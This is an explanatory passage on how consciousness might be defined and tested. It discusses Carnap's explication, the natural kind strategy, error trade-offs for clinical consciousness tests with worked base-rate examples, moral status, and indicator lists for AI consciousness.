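Finally, a theory can supply the definition. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, describe how Lamme starts from ordinary perceptual experience but ends by defining consciousness in neural terms, regardless of what the person can report.

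The choice affects the verdict on several of the people in earlier sections:

| Definition | Dreamer | Sleeper who reports no experience | Vegetative patient who imagines playing tennis on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| By examples | Conscious | Presumed unconscious, but open to revision | Conscious if she really has the mental image |
| By function (information widely available) | Unclear, because dreamers reason and control their actions poorly | Unconscious if no information was widely available | Conscious, because she uses the instruction |
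| By bedside signs | Unconscious | Unconscious | Unconscious |
| By theory (recurrence that organises a scene) | Conscious if her sensory areas organise the dream | Depends on her brain, whatever she reports | Depends on her brain, whatever she does |

### Carnap's four tests

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, which he called *explication*. He proposed four tests for the replacement:

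- *Similarity*: it should apply in most of the cases where people used the old concept, though not all.
- *Exactness*: it should have clear rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it should help scientists to state many general laws.
- *Simplicity*: it should be as simple as the other three tests allow.

Carnap's example was "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them. It was somewhat less similar to the old concept but much more fruitful, because animals that breathe through gills have far more in common with one another than animals that merely live in water.

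A hospital could define "conscious" as scoring above the cut-off on the perturbational complexity index. This definition would be exact and fairly simple, and it would match ordinary usage for most people who can report their experiences. It might also be fruitful for research on brain injury. Schwitzgebel's definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean but much less exact, and a doctor could not apply it to a silent patient without further evidence.

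Staying close to a word's ordinary meaning matters more when redefining "conscious" than it did when redefining "fish". Excluding whales from the definition of "fish" harmed nobody, but a patient whose pain falls outside a new definition of "conscious" is still in pain. A hospital can use a convenient definition for its records, provided that staff don't use it to decide whether a patient is suffering.

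### Why a definition cannot confirm itself

Suppose a researcher adopts Searle's definition, under which consciousness stops in dreamless sleep, and studies 100 dreamless sleepers. All of them will count as unconscious, but this isn't evidence for the definition, because no recording or report could have changed the result. If one of them woke and described a faint feeling of being alive, the researcher would have to conclude that the sleep was not dreamless or that the feeling was not conscious.

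The same circularity can make a theory look successful. If the researcher finds strong slow waves in all 100 sleepers, she has shown only that slow waves accompany a state she decided to call unconscious, not that they abolish experience. She needs evidence about experience that doesn't come from the definition, such as a difference between the reports people give when she wakes them during strong slow waves and during weak ones. A definition taken from a theory has the same flaw. If "conscious" just means having recurrent processing, a sleeper without it counts as unconscious whatever she is experiencing, so the case cannot support the theory.

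This assumption is easy to make by accident. In *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) list seven questions that any theory should answer, and they try to keep the questions neutral between theories. Yet they describe NREM sleep and anaesthesia as states without experience, although many people woken from these states report experiences.

Schwitzgebel also includes dreamless sleep among his negative examples, but only as something we normally think involves no experience. He allows that some negative examples may turn out to be conscious. "Phenomenal consciousness" could then still refer to the feature that the positive examples share and that people wrongly assumed the others lacked. Similarly, someone who learned the word "pink" from samples would still understand it if one of the "non-pink" samples proved to be pink in better light. Researchers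 can therefore use dreamless sleep as a provisional example of unconsciousness and later find out that some of it is conscious.

### Starting from clear cases and revising the borders

Bayne and Shea develop this idea into a method they call the *natural kind strategy*. A natural kind is a group of things that share features for a common underlying reason, as samples of gold do. Their main example is hepatitis, which doctors once diagnosed from signs such as fever and yellow skin. Researchers noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and was later linked to blood transfusions. They eventually found that different viruses caused them. Doctors now test for the viruses and can use the results to overrule a diagnosis based on symptoms.

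Applied to consciousness, the strategy has four steps:

1. Start with people who are uncontroversially conscious of something, and list the abilities and brain responses that go with their experiences.
2. Find out which of these come and go together, both between seen and unseen images and between global states.
3. Look for an underlying process that explains why they do.
4. Use that process to judge harder cases, and to correct the original signs when they conflict with it.

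The fourth step distinguishes this approach from simply checking a new measure against people's reports. If we always trusted reports over measures, no measure could show that a report was wrong.

Bayne and colleagues would test sleepers, sedated people and infants for consciousness before artificial intelligence, because these groups are closer to healthy waking adults. If two tests agree in waking adults but disagree in infants, researchers should reconsider how far to trust each test, even in adults. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, note that this strategy begins with every test that has some initial plausibility, rather than with a few that have already met a strict standard.

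Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, gives an example involving fish. When people consciously see something, they can override a response it has primed and quickly notice when a pattern they have learned no longer holds. Suppose fish could do both, and masking the image removed both abilities together, as in people. This would be good evidence that fish have the kind of processing that produces experience in us.

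The strategy could also change how sleep researchers classify a sleeper who reports no experience. If five independent measures accompany experience in waking and dreaming people, and all five are present in this sleeper, the best explanation might be that she had an experience and forgot it. If only one of the five were present, we would have more reason to think that this measure also responds to something other than consciousness.

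To extend the results beyond people, researchers would need to know why the signs occur together. Bayne and Shea compare this to recognising nitrogen, which is a gas in everyday conditions. Chemists who understand its structure can recognise it when it is liquid, because they know that being a gas depends on temperature and pressure. Someone who knew only that nitrogen is usually a gas could not do this, and researchers' current knowledge of consciousness in people is more like that person's.

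### There may be no single kind

Bayne and Shea accept that the strategy fails if consciousness is not a natural kind. Mckilliam thinks several real processes may be involved, including self-monitoring, perceptual processing and the wide availability of information. These could form overlapping groups of features, each with its own explanation.

In 2018 the philosopher Ian Phillips raised a related worry, that researchers disagree too much about which evidence to start from. Bayne and Shea reply that most researchers accept many of the same signs of consciousness, and that groups with different starting points should converge on the same kind as they add more evidence. This is plausible if there is only one kind, but if there are several, researchers who start from slightly different evidence could settle on different ones.

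Mckilliam illustrates this with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. For the equation x² = 1, each new guess is the average of the previous guess and 1 divided by that guess. Starting from 0.5, we get 1.25, then 1.025, then about 1.0003, approaching 1. Starting from −0.5, we get the same numbers with a minus sign, approaching −1. Both sequences become more precise, but the starting guess determines which solution they approach. Similarly, a researcher who mainly trusts what people report may arrive at self-monitoring, while one who mainly trusts how accurately they respond may arrive at perceptual processing.

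Choosing a definition becomes harder when researchers move beyond humans. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* asks whether any one group of properties could support generalisations across people, animals and artificial systems. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* concludes that no general theory is attainable, and recommends using many markers, each for a limited range of cases.

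Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that the natural kind strategy cannot be neutral between theories, because judging which explanation is best depends on what a researcher already believes. That dependence rules out complete neutrality, but two researchers can still share enough background beliefs to compare explanations without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

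Finding several kinds would still be progress. Hepatitis turned out to be more than one disease, and doctors now test for each virus separately. Such a discovery would be harder to use in studying consciousness, because researchers would also have to work out which kinds, if any, involve experience.

### Do people mean the same thing?

Schwitzgebel's method works only if his examples bring the same feature to everyone's mind. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has some evidence that people understand the word "consciousness" very differently. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (2023), he recalls spending about ten years asking people, mostly academics, what they were referring to when they called themselves conscious. From roughly 30 conversations, he lists 17 different answers. They include introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, knowing where one's limbs are,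 and the feeling of being awake, which those who gave that answer contrasted with dreamless sleep.

Critch argues that these differences are easy to miss because nearly everyone uses "consciousness" for something they value in themselves. They can all agree that conscious beings matter, but only until someone asks what they mean by "conscious". He calls this a "conflationary alliance". When he told people about the other answers, they seemed surprised more than 80% of the time.

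He reported the answers from memory, with few notes, and he says the interviews were very informal. A more serious problem is that he asked people not to settle for words like "experience" and "awareness", and to describe the structure of the process instead. This probably led some of them to give a theory of consciousness instead of the meaning of the word. Their theories could differ even if they meant the same thing, just as two doctors could disagree about the cause of hepatitis while meaning the same disease. A better test of Schwitzgebel's assumption would be to give people his examples and see whether they sorted new cases the same way.

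The interviews are still a good reason to ask what someone means by consciousness before arguing with them. A person who thinks of consciousness as being awake and one who thinks of it as feeling pleasure and pain will disagree about whether a frightened dreamer is conscious, even if they know the same facts.

### How sure is sure enough?

A good definition makes clear what a test should detect, but the test will still give some wrong results. Shea and Bayne point out that any criterion for judging other people conscious must reflect how harmful false positives are compared with false negatives. How to act on a result also depends on the prior probability of consciousness.

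A hypothetical test for consciousness has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A hospital gives it to two groups of 2,000 patients. In one group 5% are conscious, and in the other 50% are.

| | 5% conscious | 50% conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious patients who pass | 95 of 100 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Unconscious patients who pass | 190 of 1,900 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Chance that a patient who passes is conscious | 33% | 90% |
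| Chance that a patient who fails is conscious | 0.3% | 5.3% |

A positive result is much weaker evidence in the first group because most of the patients are unconscious. Even a 10% error rate among them produces twice as many false positives as true positives.

Suppose that withholding pain relief from a conscious patient is 20 times as bad as giving it to an unconscious one. If the chance that she is conscious is *p*, the expected harm is 20*p* from withholding pain relief and 1 − *p* from giving it. Giving it is better when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. A doctor should therefore treat a patient from the first group who passes the test, although she is probably unconscious. In the second group, even patients who fail are slightly above the threshold, so the doctor should treat everyone and doesn't need the test for this decision.

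The figure of 20 is a moral judgement, and the starting probability is often little more than a guess. Bayne and colleagues admit that such probabilities are hard to specify, but think stating them at least makes people's assumptions visible. *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases* proposes combining several tests, with different weights, into an overall probability that could guide practical decisions. Combining tests helps most when their errors differ, whereas two tests that both require a patient to understand speech will miss many of the same people.

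A test's sensitivity also depends on how "conscious" is defined. A command-following test will be more sensitive if "conscious" means able to follow instructions than if it means having any experience at all.

### Will this patient suffer during surgery?

This question is about experiences that feel bad at the time. Defining consciousness as having any experience at all is too broad here, because a patient having a pleasant dream is conscious but not suffering. Responsiveness and later memory are poor substitutes, because a paralysed patient can suffer without moving and then forget it. Whether she remembers the operation also matters to her, but it is a separate question.

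A test is best calibrated on patients under similar drugs who can still move one hand and report whether they are in pain. Natural sleepers are less useful because they are not having surgery and have not received an anaesthetic.

Missing someone's suffering is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so the test should have high sensitivity, even if this causes some false alarms. But a false alarm can lead to extra anaesthetic, which can lower blood pressure dangerously, so it is more harmful for a frail patient than for a healthy one.

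### Does this brain-injured patient have experiences?

Here, any experience counts as consciousness, whether or not it is connected to the surroundings. A family may also want to know whether the patient has experiences at other times, which a single recording cannot show.

Researchers should calibrate a test for consciousness on people with brain injuries who can communicate, as well as on healthy volunteers. Patients with locked-in syndrome show that someone who barely moves can be conscious, but Shea and Bayne warn against using them as a model of a vegetative patient's experience. Locked-in patients have a localised injury and a rich mental life, whereas any experience in the vegetative state is likely to be fragmented, perhaps like delirium or dreaming.

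How researchers interpret a result also depends on which abilities they associate with consciousness. Some critics suggested that the woman who appeared to imagine playing tennis had only reacted automatically to the words. Shea and Bayne answer that unconscious reactions to words usually fade in less than a second, whereas her brain activity lasted 30 seconds. A healthy volunteer who heard "The man played tennis", without being asked to imagine anything, did not show the same activity. Shea and Bayne think there is a strong case that she was acting intentionally, but not proof that she was conscious.

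A false negative is usually worse in this case too. Staff may give a patient too little pain relief, or her family may agree to end treatment because they believe she feels nothing. A false positive can give the family years of false hope. Shea and Bayne don't say how to weigh these errors, because they think this is partly an ethical question. Evidence that she has experiences wouldn't settle whether to continue treatment, which also depends on what her life is like and what she would have wanted.

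### What distinguishes seen from unseen images?

A psychologist studying masked arrows wants to know whether a particular content is conscious in someone who is awake. Rosenthal and Weisberg call this *state consciousness*, as opposed to the *creature consciousness* of a person who is awake and responsive.

The natural cases for calibration are trials in which the same display is sometimes seen and sometimes not. Researchers can ask viewers what they saw and check how accurately they respond, but these two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, as in blindsight. According to Mckilliam, Phillips argues that people with blindsight have poor conscious vision that they are reluctant to report, while Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau disagree.

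The more serious error depends on the psychologist's claim. If she claims that the brain can process an arrow without consciousness, the main danger is counting a faintly seen arrow as unseen. If she claims that some brain response occurs only with consciousness, the opposite mistake could give her a false counterexample. Neither error hurts the viewer, so she can discard unclear trials, but a doctor cannot set aside patients whose state is unclear.

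### Which beings matter morally?

Philosophers disagree about which kind of consciousness gives a being moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Bayne and colleagues describe four views. On the most popular, a being must be capable of experiences that feel good or bad. On a less common view, it need only be capable of any experience at all. On a third, more complex experiences give a being higher status, and on a fourth, moral status depends on self-consciousness.

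The first two views refer to a capacity, and sleep shows why. Suppose a woman is in deep sleep and has no experience. It would still be seriously wrong to kill her painlessly, and she keeps her moral status while she sleeps. She would lose it every night if only beings with current experiences mattered. One natural explanation is that she still has the capacity for experience, which a brain-dead patient has lost.

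The example doesn't prove that capacity is what matters, because the sleeper also has plans, relationships and a past. A newly created adult with a working brain who had never been awake would have the capacity but none of these. If killing him would be just as wrong as killing the sleeper, the capacity seems to be enough. If it would be less wrong, some of the sleeper's moral status depends on the life she has already had. People may well disagree about this case.

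"Capacity" needs a definition. The sleeper can have experiences as soon as someone wakes her, and an anaesthetised patient can have them once the drug wears off. An early embryo, however, would first have to grow a brain. If the definition covered anything that could one day become conscious, it would include the embryo, and the example of the sleeper gives us no reason to accept that.

Being conscious in some sense may also not be enough for full moral status. *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state* expresses doubt that following commands in a scanner shows that vegetative patients have the kind of consciousness that would justify this status. Someone who accepts the most popular view would want to know whether these patients can feel pain or pleasure, and imagining a game of tennis does not show that they can.

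Calibration is hardest for this question, because researchers must extend results from people to beings that cannot report anything. A false negative could lead people to ignore suffering in a huge number of animals. Bayne and colleagues note that some people therefore favour a precautionary approach, which accepts weaker evidence and more false positives. But protecting beings that feel nothing could take resources from those that can feel.

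Lists of indicators are one attempt to make such judgements about AI systems without choosing a single theory. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators from several theories. The indicators include recurrent processing, organised perceptual representations, the ability to monitor how reliable one's own perceptions are, and a model of one's own attention. The more of these indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. The list assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of, and Mckilliam points out that this is still hotly disputed.

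The list also has the same over-attribution problem as the theories behind it. Unlike with the invented test, nobody can convert the number of indicators into a probability, because there are no agreed cases of conscious AI systems to calibrate it on.
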